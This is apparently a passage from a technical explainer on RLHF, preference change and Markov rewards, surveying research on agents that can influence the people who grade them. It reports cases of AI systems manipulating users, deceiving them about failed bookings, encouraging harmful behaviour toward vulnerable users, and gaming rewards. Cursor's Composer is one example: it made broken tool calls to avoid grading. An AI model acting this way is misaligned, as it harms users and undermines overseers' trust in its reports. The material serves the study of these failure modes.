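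Noise makes it even harder to tell when preferences have changed. When 60% of annotators prefer one reply, a single vote for the other is little evidence of a change. A lab would need about 50 new comparisons of that pair to have a 90% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

Preferences may also change gradually, with no clear switches to count. Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, study a system that summarises product reviews for users whose interests change. They describe each user by a list of weights that add up to 1, and measure drift by the total change in those weights:

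$$V_T = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \lVert w_t - w_{t-1} \rVert_1$$

A user who goes from caring 70% about durability and 30% about price to caring equally about both has used up $0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4$ of this budget, whether the change took a day or a year. A budget of zero means preferences are stationary. Roy and colleagues also subtract each user's typical rating before learning from a new one, so that a generous user's routine praise doesn't count as strong evidence. They prove regret bounds for their method, but the bounds apply to a substitute loss calculated from the ratings, not to usefulness to the user.

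A rough calculation shows why the budget $V_T$ matters. Suppose a learner estimates what a user wants by averaging the last $w$ ratings. Random noise adds an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{w}$, which favours a large $w$. Drift adds an error of up to about $w \cdot V_T/T$, because the oldest ratings are $w$ rounds out of date, and this favours a small $w$. The total error is smallest when $w$ is proportional to $(T/V_T)^{2/3}$, and the error per round is then proportional to $(V_T/T)^{1/3}$. Drift that is eight times slower therefore only halves the error. If preferences keep changing at a steady rate, the error settles at a level above zero, however long the learner runs.

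For this reason, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest learning rates that do not shrink to zero. With a constant rate of 0.01, the learner's estimates depend mostly on roughly the last 100 experiences, whereas with the shrinking rates in Watkins and Dayan's theorem, they depend on an ever longer history. A frozen reward model is an extreme case because it reflects no feedback from after the day the annotators finished. It can also become outdated as the policy's outputs move away from the text the annotators saw.

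These calculations all take as given how the user's preferences change over time, so they do not cover a learner whose replies influence that change.

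## What happens when the agent can change the person who grades it?

A chatbot's replies partly determine what someone who talks to it every day will believe and enjoy next month. If training rewards the chatbot for that person's approval, changing the person can become a way to get more of it. By contrast, when users get bored or a public health campaign changes people's minds about antibiotics, a learner has to keep up with changes it did not cause.

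*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this situation as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), which adds a cognitive state $\theta$ to the usual states and actions. This state covers anything about the person that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods, and each value of $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta(s,a)$. The transition rule becomes $P(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$, so an action can change the world, the person or both.

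In the paper's main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob or leave him alone. Showing them makes or keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist, while leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. Bob's evaluation of each action depends on which state he is in.

| | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

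Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and scores each action as it happens. Over $H$ steps, leaving him alone gets a total reward of $10H$. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step gets $-100$ at the first step and $100$ at each later step, for a total of $100H - 200$.

| Number of steps | Always leave him alone | Always influence him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
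| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influencing Bob is therefore the best policy for any horizon above two. With an infinite horizon, it is best whenever the discount factor is above 0.55. If the agent can observe Bob's cognitive state, the conditions of Watkins and Dayan's theorem can all hold, and Q-learning will then converge to the policy that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even if the agent has no wish to manipulate anyone.

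Carroll and colleagues define a policy as influencing a person if the person's cognitive state develops differently than it would have if the agent had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person. They deliberately include side effects, so the definition covers an agent that changes people by accident while pursuing something else.

### Adding the person to the state

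The person's cognitive state $\theta$ can go into the state description, just as the count of past services can in the factory example. The new state is the pair $(s, \theta)$, and the reward for an action is whatever the person in state $\theta$ says it is. This is an ordinary Markov decision process with a fixed reward function, so the Bellman equation applies again.

The repair does not show that the answer is good. Scoring each step by the person's state at that step is only one possible rule. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent any rule for scoring the whole history. The construction records the full history in the state, gives no reward until the end, and then gives the score that the rule assigns to that history. It works equally well for a rule that favours natural Bob and one that favours Bob the conspiracy theorist, so it can't help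 anyone choose between them.

A second example has the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She scores a nudge at −100 while tired and at +100 once she has energy. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but the other system to leave Bob alone. No rule based only on the numbers can do both. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description of the two cases might separate them, but a lab would have to get that description from people whose answers also depend on their current state.

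Scoring each step as it happens can even reward an agent for doing what no version of the person prefers. Suppose someone in an ordinary mood scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but scores them at 25 and 20 after being influenced. Both versions prefer inaction by 5 points. Over ten steps, constant inaction earns 50, while nine acts of influence followed by one of inaction earn 185. The agent gains because the influenced person gives higher scores to everything.

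This also affects reward models that learn from comparisons. Both versions of the person would choose inaction, so a model couldn't learn the 20-point gap between the two states from their comparisons. As before, adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change which reply is best when there is only one turn. Over several turns, however, each reply helps determine the next prompt, so an arbitrary constant attached to that next prompt can change which reply is best now.

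A defender of step-by-step scoring might say that if natural Bob dreads spending years as a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first exposure much lower than −100. Over 1,000 steps, that score would have to be below −89,900 to remove the incentive. Carroll and colleagues reply that Bob the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores to restore it, and the two could keep countering each other's changes forever. Adding scores from different versions of a person assumes a common scale, and philosophers dispute whether one exists.

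### Whose evaluation should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Five of them are enough to show the difficulty.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What the agent does to Bob | Similar training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob at each step | Converts him if there are at least three steps | Recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning; TAMER |
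| Final reward | Bob at the end | Converts him, even with only one step | RLHF, if each token is a step |
| Initial reward | Bob at the start | Leaves natural Bob alone; keeps a conspiracy theorist as he is | A reward model fitted once and then used for long conversations |
| Myopic reward | Bob now, for the next step only | Same as initial reward | RLHF, if each reply is a step; most recommender systems |
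| Unambiguous desirability | Every Bob the agent could produce | Always leaves him alone | Carroll and colleagues' own proposal |

Final reward gives the agent a stronger incentive to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist than real-time reward does, because his earlier objections don't count. If he ends up as one, he gives +100 to every step that took him there, including the first. The argument for final reward is that people often judge an experience more accurately once it is over.

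An agent that maximizes initial reward can prevent people from changing their minds, even though initial reward seems safer because the agent gains nothing by changing the evaluator. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the lab asks for his preferences, the agent will keep him one, and will pull him back if he recovers. It can also push people away from the preferences it serves. Suppose Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves his original ambition will make him a poet and keep encouraging him to write, however miserable he becomes.

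Unambiguous desirability requires every possible version of the person to find the policy at least as good as inaction:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{inaction}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Among the policies that pass, the agent picks one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making another worse off. This allows some influence. Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, but every future Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the agent may encourage either career. But Bob's natural self rejects any exposure, so only inaction passes. Tired Diana rules out every nudge, so the rule would make her trainer useless.

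Inaction also has no clear meaning for a chatbot that has to reply or a news feed that has to show something. Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction in their clickbait example, and they admit the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

RLHF appears twice in the table because the comparison depends on what counts as a step. If a reply contains many steps, RLHF resembles final reward, because the annotator's opinions may shift as they read and they judge the reply at the end. If the whole reply is one step, RLHF resembles myopic reward, because the reply earns one score and training ignores everything afterwards. Either way, training rewards a reply for persuading the annotator as they read it, but not for raising the scores of later replies.

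*Constructive Alignment* (2026), a later paper on preference change, agrees that aligning an AI system with changing preferences is underdetermined until someone decides which preferences count, a decision that no amount of data about Bob would settle.

### How far ahead the agent plans

In Bob's case, an agent that planned only two steps ahead would not manipulate him. But Carroll and colleagues show that the training horizon has three separate effects, and through one of them a shorter horizon can encourage manipulation.

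A longer horizon lets the agent learn forms of influence that take many steps. If making someone dependent on a chatbot takes 20 conversations, an agent trained on single conversations cannot discover the whole strategy.

More time also lets the agent recover an initial loss of reward, as it did with Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two cognitive states and an irreversible change between them. If the agent can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it could without it, influence becomes optimal for a long enough horizon, because the gains eventually exceed the finite loss from causing the change. If the agent loses 1,000 points causing the change and then gains one extra point per step, it recovers the loss after 1,000 steps.

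But a longer horizon can also keep a system from doing harm that pays off only in the short term. Suppose a trusting reader gives 5 points to ordinary news and 8 to clickbait, but after one clickbait story stops trusting the site and gives only 2 to everything. A myopic system shows clickbait because 8 is more than 5. A system that plans two steps ahead compares clickbait now, which leads to a total of $8 + 2 = 10$, with news now and clickbait next, which totals $5 + 8 = 13$, so it shows the news. If it makes a new two-step plan before every story, it never shows clickbait. If the reader is leaving after the second story, it shows clickbait last, because the loss of trust can't lower any later scores.

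According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait. They warn that a system that plans far enough ahead to avoid clickbait may also plan far enough ahead to influence viewers in another way, by making viewing addictive.

A system can optimise over a long horizon without explicitly planning that far ahead, which can make its horizon hard to judge. For example, a video site might always pick the next video with the highest predicted viewing time for the rest of the session. Its predictions include what viewers will do later, although it looks myopic because it makes one choice at a time. If the site then collects data on the new choices, updates its predictions and repeats the process, it is using policy iteration, a standard way of solving a reinforcement learning problem. With accurate predictions and stable viewers, this converges to the policy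 that maximises viewing over the whole session, so the effective horizon is the length of time that the metric covers.

### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a lab trains a chatbot on its users' approval (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to users played by other language models, which gave some replies positive feedback and others negative. The researchers trained the chatbot on that feedback, then repeated the process with the new version.

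Within a few rounds, the chatbot developed a different problem in each of four settings. As a therapist, it encouraged drug use when users told it about temptations such as drugs. When a booking tool returned an error the user could not see, it claimed that the booking had succeeded. It left out the risks when advising users about trying something harmful for the first time, and it agreed with extreme views when users asked about politics.

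At first, all the simulated users rewarded such replies. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy, so they made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving the rest proper advice. The result held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

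Being rare gives vulnerable users little protection because the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty applies to each prompt separately and does not depend on how many users send that kind of prompt. If the chatbot can tell the two groups apart, the best reply to a vulnerable user is the same whether such users make up 2% of the population or all of it. Rarity only makes the pattern slower to learn and harder to notice in the averages. Williams and colleagues used a different training algorithm, but the same reasoning applies to any method that can learn a separate response for each kind of user.

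Attempts to prevent the behaviour worked only partly. Adding standard safety data to the training set did little in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the examples. The researchers also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but the chatbot could still learn consistently harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

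Ordinary safety tests would have missed much of this. The most harmful models often scored about the same as the original on tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. When 2% of users were gameable, the difference in scores disappeared. Adding safety data improved the scores but left the harmful therapy behaviour largely in place.

The simulated users were designed to reward bad replies, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do so. It also involved less changing of people than one might expect from the theory. In the therapy and political settings, each conversation contained a single reply, so the chatbot was exploiting dispositions that users already had. The advice setting is closest to Bob's case, because a user could act on the advice, have a good experience and then rate the chatbot more highly. Williams and colleagues call that setup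 unrealistic. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, but training was unstable, so we can't infer much about what better methods would learn.

### Live users over many turns

Influencing the grader can most clearly raise an agent's reward when the same person keeps talking to the agent and grading it. The company Cursor already trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a test with users, the training made dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less common.

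Composer also learned to avoid bad grades. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a broken command to read a file. The model began making broken requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, so the failures never counted against it. Later it increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward. In both cases, the model could improve its grades by controlling which of its actions were graded, without changing anyone's mind. Feedback currently arrives within about an hour, but Cursor plans to train on longer tasks, which would give any influence more time to improve the model's grades.

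There is good evidence that chatbots change how people respond to them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran randomised trials with 3,534 people in the UK. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it act warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. About 2,000 participants talked to one version every weekday for four weeks, and the rest had a single conversation.

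In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, people became sadder about their conversations ending, and their sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Those versions also made people more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future.

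The incentive therefore depends on what the lab measures. A system trained on first-session ratings would overvalue warmth, and a longer horizon would correct some of that, as it did with clickbait. Training a system on whether people come back might reward it for fostering attachment even as people enjoy it less. Kirk and colleagues set the chatbots' behaviour themselves, so their trials show that chatbots can influence people, but not that training would lead them to do so.

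Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

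Some users had acted on false beliefs that the chatbot had confirmed, for instance by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of them still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. Like Bob after his conversion, they would give the system a good final grade. Others regretted sending personal messages that the chatbot had written for them, so later judgement does sometimes correct earlier approval. We can't tell from the data whether the same people would have rated a franker reply lower. Severe cases are rare, but that is not very reassuring given what Williams and colleagues found about the 2%.

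### Annotators who read one reply

A paid annotator usually judges a reply and moves on, so training doesn't reward the policy for any lasting effect on them. The policy can still get a higher grade by persuading the annotator while they read the reply.

Suppose that in the antibiotics example the base policy corrects the user 80% of the time, plainly agrees 19% of the time, and 1% of the time agrees and adds a confident but false explanation of how antibiotics kill cold viruses. As before, 60% of annotators prefer plain agreement to the correction. The false explanation convinces some of the others, if only until they submit their choice, so 75% prefer it to the correction. This puts its score $\ln 3$ (about 1.10) above the correction's. At an optimisation strength of 5, the false explanation rises from 1% to 52% of replies, and the correction falls from 80% to 17%.

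Williams and colleagues point out that annotators have an important protection because the policy normally knows nothing about the person who will judge its reply. It can therefore learn only the kinds of persuasion that work on annotators in general. This protection weakens when annotators hold the conversations themselves, because their messages reveal information about them.

Labs also influence annotators on purpose, through training and written guidelines. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how designers might get people to express preferences the way a learning algorithm assumes they do. The algorithm might assume that people prefer whichever stretch of behaviour earned more total reward. Designers at least choose that standard openly, whereas a policy that persuades its graders moves them toward whatever it already tends to write.

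### Frozen reward models

Once a reward model's parameters are fixed, the policy can find text that the model scores too highly, but it can't change the model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Meta's chatbot, whose users could respond to a message with a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and used its scores, along with scores for helpfulness and safety, to train new versions of the chatbot.

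In a live test, the chatbot version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, an increase from about 10 to 13 per 10,000 messages. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Users often gave a heart when ending a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of the chatbot's messages containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still talking. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

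The extra hearts came from real people, so the reward model had correctly learned something they liked, probably the more cheerful tone. The needless goodbyes came from an error in the reward model, which treated a sign of satisfaction as its cause. Both results could have occurred without any change in the users' preferences.

Training over several turns doesn't solve this problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes training in which a chatbot gave up to four replies to a simulated patient. The scores from the fixed reward model kept rising, but the chatbot's performance on MindEval, a separate evaluation, improved at first and then declined. The chatbot exploited some of the same weaknesses as in single-reply training, such as the reward model's tendency to give high scores to several questions in a row.

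A frozen reward model can also reward the agent for changing the user, who is still part of the environment even though someone else now does the grading. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose reward model reflects what a user, Charlie, wanted at the outset. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy ways of thinking at that time, the chatbot would keep encouraging them, even after he might have begun to question them himself.

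Labs can update the reward model with fresh ratings, but those ratings may come from people who have spent months with the previous policy. Once converted, Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories, and the new reward model would learn to reward them. This could happen even if each round of training optimized only the next reply and gave the policy no incentive to affect later rounds.

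## Does the reward depend only on the current state?

Whether a reward has the Markov property depends on what counts as the state. When the whole reply is one action, the state is just the prompt. Researchers call this the bandit description, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", because the episode ends after one action and its reward.

In the token-level description, the state includes the text so far, so a reward that seems to depend on history can be Markov. Suppose a grader wants the last sentence of a reply to answer a question raised in the first. The first sentence is still part of the state when the model writes the last one. Any fixed rule for scoring a finished text is therefore a function of the final state and action.

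When the state is the whole text so far, almost no state comes up twice. The factory agent meets a worn machine many times and can average what happens. If a language model chooses between two equally likely tokens at every step, the chance that two of its replies share their first 20 tokens is about one in a million. A table of values therefore won't work, and the model needs a neural network to estimate the value of a new text from similar ones. The reward also arrives only once, at the end of the text.

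In the bandit description, each reply is a single action, so there are no intermediate steps. But the agent then has an enormous number of possible actions, and two replies that differ only by a comma count as unrelated actions.

Lambert explains that the choice affects how training code assigns credit to tokens. Bandit-style algorithms compute one advantage for the whole reply, typically its score minus the average score of other replies to the same prompt, and apply it to every token. Token-level algorithms usually train a second network, the value function, to predict the final score from the text so far. A token then gets credit if it raises the prediction.

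### Finding the token that mattered

Suppose a 1,000-token answer about antibiotics contains one wrong token, "bacteria" where it should have "viruses", and loses a comparison because of it. The annotator chooses between two answers, so the choice carries at most one bit of information. Identifying the wrong token among 1,000 takes $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, so the lab would need at least ten comparisons, even if it could design each one to rule out half the remaining tokens and the annotators never made mistakes. If annotators choose the better answer only 60% of the time, each comparison carries about 0.03 bits and the minimum rises to about 340.

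Ordinary training doesn't design its comparisons this way. A bandit-style algorithm makes all 1,000 tokens of a losing reply less likely, including the 999 that were fine. These errors average out over many samples, because a harmless word appears in winning replies about as often as in losing ones, but learning this way is slow and noisy.

The method of dividing a reply's score among its tokens can also matter. One common method gives every reply the same total weight, so each token in a 100-token reply gets ten times the weight of each token in a 1,000-token reply. A long bad reply is therefore penalized less per token than a short one. Lambert warns that biases of this kind can make a model overthink or steer it away from strategies that need more tokens.

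Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its original derivation treated each reply as a single action, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out, but *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) shows that it also works at the level of tokens. Rearranging the earlier formula for the best policy $\pi^*$ gives

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(x) + \sum_t \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

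where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. Each token's share of the score depends on how much more likely training made it.

Suppose every reply that agrees with the user's claim about antibiotics begins with "Sure", every correction begins with "Actually", and annotators care about nothing else. At an optimisation strength of 5, the probability of "Sure" rises from 20% to 65%, so its share of the credit is $\tfrac15\ln(0.65/0.20)$, or 0.24. The probability of "Actually" falls from 80% to 35%, so its share is −0.17. The difference is the 0.41 that the annotators' choices implied, and every later token gets zero. This division of the credit is sensible, but it assumes that training has already found the best policy. The formula doesn't reduce the number of comparisons needed to find that policy.

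### One label per episode

An agent can learn from even less feedback than a comparison. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that gets a single label at the end of each episode, 1 for success and 0 for failure. One example is a robot that folds clothes. Scoring each movement would be hard, but a person can easily see whether the clothes ended up folded.

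Their proof needs a parametric model of the labels:

$$P(\text{label} = 1 \mid \tau) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot \phi(\tau)}}$$

Here $\tau$ is everything that happened in the episode, $\phi(\tau)$ is a list of $d$ features that the agent can compute, and $w$ is a list of $d$ weights that it must learn. For a chatbot, the features might include how long the reply is and whether it corrects a false claim. A label for one reply then helps the agent predict the labels of replies with similar features. With ten features, the agent has ten weights to learn, however many replies are possible.

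After each episode, the algorithm fits the weights to all past labels. It then adds a bonus for episodes with unfamiliar features and chooses the policy with the highest combined score. Apart from logarithmic factors, its regret over $N$ episodes grows in proportion to $\sqrt N$, so with a hundred times as many episodes, the average regret per episode falls to a tenth.

However, part of the bound grows with $d^{3.5}$. Going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies that part by ten million, so the bound would be useless for a reward model with billions of parameters. A lab doesn't start with a list of the right features. The main algorithm may also be too slow to run, since Chatterji and colleagues need further assumptions to make it computationally efficient. Still, the theorem establishes that one bit per episode can be enough when the labels depend on only a few unknown numbers.

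They also note that the best policy may depend on history, even if the features add up over the steps. This is because the logistic curve is S-shaped. Suppose an agent has one step left. It can play safe, which leaves its running total $w \cdot \phi$ unchanged, or gamble, which adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability.

| Running total | Chance of success if it plays safe | Chance of success if it gambles |
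|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 14% |
| +3 | 95% | 86% |

The agent should gamble when it is behind and play safe when it is ahead, even if its situation is otherwise the same. A language model can compute the running total from its own text, so this is not a problem as long as the text contains everything that affects the label.

### Graders with hidden states

The reader's score often depends on things that aren't in the text. The reader may be in a bad mood, be skimming, or have seen the same joke in an earlier answer. Suppose readers score a long explanation and a short answer as follows.

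| | Long explanation | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Patient reader | 10 | 6 |
| Irritable reader | 0 | 6 |

If half of all readers are patient, the long explanation averages a reward of 5 and the short answer 6, so a policy that can't observe the reader's mood should give the short answer. A policy that could observe it would average 8. The model can't gain those 2 points by writing more unless something in the conversation reveals the mood.

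If readers' moods are independent of what the model writes, they act like noise and the lab can average over them. But the average depends on the mix of moods. If the lab collects its ratings in the morning, when 80% of readers are patient, the long explanation averages 8. The reward model learns to give it the higher score, and users who are patient only half the time get replies they rate 5 on average instead of 6.

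*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) adds such hidden states to the theory. At step $h$ the grader has an internal state $u_h$, such as amusement, frustration or confidence that the text is making progress. This state can depend on everything that has happened so far, including earlier internal states. The reward is $r_h(s_h, u_h, a_h)$. The agent doesn't see the internal state or the reward. It sees only feedback, such as a thumbs-up, whose probability depends on the reward.

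Kausik and colleagues prove that a policy's value stays the same if one replaces the hidden states with their probabilities given the visible history. The expected reward then depends only on what the agent can see, but that may include the entire history. They also show that an agent restricted to memoryless policies can suffer linear regret, which means that its total shortfall against the best policy grows in proportion to the number of episodes. For example, suppose half of all users mention early on that they use metric units, the other half mention imperial units, and everyone wants the final answer in the units they mentioned. A chatbot that cannot see the start of the conversation will get half the answers wrong, however long it trains. This could happen to a language model if the conversation grows too long and the software drops the beginning.

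The paper's main guarantees also assume that the internal state is a fixed, though unknown, function of the visible history. This assumption can describe a reader who gets annoyed by the third apology in a reply. An annotator's bad night of sleep isn't in that history, so the assumption doesn't directly cover it, though a lab might treat its effect as noise. Memory across prompts is harder to handle. An annotator may tire of a joke after reading it in the policy's replies to other prompts, but the theory treats those replies as separate episodes.

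### What feedback along the way buys

Kausik and colleagues use a combination lock to show the value of intermediate feedback. If a lock with six digits, each with ten options, gives no sign until the whole combination is right, a thief may have to try a million combinations. If it clicks after each correct digit, 60 tries are enough. In the paper, the thief sometimes misses the click. If each correct digit clicks only a quarter of the time, the thief can try every option 20 times, which takes at most 1,200 tries and reduces the chance of missing a given digit to 0.3%.

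Two of the paper's algorithms learn the reward at each step separately, and their guarantees for the lock remain exponential in the number of digits even with a click after each digit. A third links each step's value to the next and has a polynomial guarantee. The paper proves that no algorithm can avoid exponential dependence on the number of digits when feedback comes only at the end. This doesn't contradict Chatterji and colleagues, because a lock that reveals nothing about partly correct combinations has no short list of useful features.

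If a learner treats the result of a comparison as an ordinary reward for the pair of policies that wrote the two replies, it does best by pairing a good policy with a terrible one, because that pair wins by the largest margin. Half the replies then stay terrible. Kausik and colleagues prove that this approach always leads to linear regret when both replies count toward the regret. They instead choose both policies from those that could still turn out to be the best, and run the pair whose comparison is most uncertain.

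For a chatbot, a click might be a reader's reaction after each paragraph. If the second paragraph annoys the reader, a single score at the end lowers the credit for the whole reply, while separate reactions show where the annoyance began. But an annoyed reader may also mark down a good third paragraph, so its score still depends on the second.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

A clinic's chatbot recommends drug A or drug B, which are equally good, to two patients with the same condition. The clinic doesn't mind which drug it recommends as long as both patients get the same one. Let $a_1$ and $b_1$ be the rewards for recommending A and B to the first patient, and $a_2$ and $b_2$ the rewards for the second. Both consistent policies should earn more than either mixed one, which would require

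$$(a_1 + a_2) + (b_1 + b_2) > (a_1 + b_2) + (b_1 + a_2)$$

The two sides contain the same four numbers, so this is impossible, and therefore no way of scoring the replies one at a time can express what the clinic wants.

The example follows a result by Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021). *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves that some tasks cannot be captured by any Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state). One such task is to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their algorithm finds a suitable reward, or determines that none exists, in polynomial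 time.

Putting more into the state solves the clinic's problem, because a grader who sees both recommendations together can reward a match. If the clinic doesn't care which drug it recommends, it can also reward recommending A to everyone, but this rules out an equally good policy. For language models, the result applies to goals that span separate conversations, such as treating similar people alike or giving a variety of answers to the same question. It doesn't prevent a lab from rewarding consistent spelling within one essay, because the model's state already includes its whole reply.

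Another option is to use several scores. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some set of Markov rewards can always pick out the acceptable deterministic policies. In the clinic, the first score could be +1 for giving A to the first patient and −1 for giving A to the second, with the signs reversed in the second score. A policy that gives both patients the same drug totals zero on both scores, and one that gives them different drugs is negative on one score, so the clinic can require that neither total be negative. But a chatbot that flips a coin for each patient also averages zero on both scores, so it would pass despite giving the patients different drugs half the time. This matters because language models normally choose their words partly at random.

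When does a Markov reward exist? Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give five conditions on preferences between histories, some of which may involve chance. The first four are the classic axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: anyone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
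- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The first four conditions guarantee a utility $u$ for every history, and the reward for a step can be the amount that step adds to $u$. That reward may depend on everything that came before. If a language model's state is the entire text, the state already contains that history, so the first four conditions are enough.

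The fifth condition removes the dependence on history. It requires that for any first step $t$ and any continuation $h$,

$$u(t \text{ followed by } h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1. The first step can weaken a preference between two continuations but can't reverse it. The clinic's preferences break this rule, because A is the better second recommendation after A and the worse one after B. The discount $\gamma(t)$ can vary from step to step, a generalisation that Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had defended with a similar set of axioms.

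Completeness may be the hardest of the five for human graders to satisfy. Some philosophers think that values such as justice and mercy can't always be compared, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward function can't represent goals that involve incomparable values.

Two Markov rewards may not combine into a single Markov reward. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example in which an agent chooses each day between play and work. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the two discounted totals.

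| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again and ends up with the worst plan in the table. Pitis proves that in general no Markov reward can combine aims with different discount factors while keeping the agent consistent over time. Adding one number per aim, its current weight, to the state fixes this. After a day of play, the weight on play drops to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9. Working forever is then worth 2.70 and playing one more day first is worth 2.68, so the agent starts work. The problem doesn't arise for single replies, which labs score without discounting, but it could for a tutor that weighs a student's enjoyment today against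 an exam next year.

### Scoring the steps

Labs can reduce the credit assignment problem by scoring a reply in parts. A process reward model scores every step of the reasoning, typically after training on labels that mark each step as correct, neutral or incorrect. For a solution with 20 steps, these labels can carry up to 32 bits, compared with one bit for a label that marks only the answer as right or wrong. The model scores each step based on the prompt and all earlier steps, so its scores can be Markov even when a step makes sense only given an earlier one.

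The lab then has to combine the scores. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the model gives nine of them a 95% chance of being correct and the other 20%. The average is 88%, the minimum is 20% and the product is 13%. The average stays high even though the one bad step may have ruined the solution. According to Lambert's 2026 edition, step labels record whether a step is correct, but not necessarily whether it helps solve the problem. If the lab added up the scores, a policy could therefore earn more by padding its solution with trivial correct steps, much like the virtual dog that collected praise by walking in circles.

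Paying for progress avoids this. Let $\hat V(s)$ be the estimated chance that a solution will end up correct, given the text so far, and let the reward for a step be the change in $\hat V$. Over the whole solution, the changes add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)\big] = \hat V(s_T) - \hat V(s_0)$$

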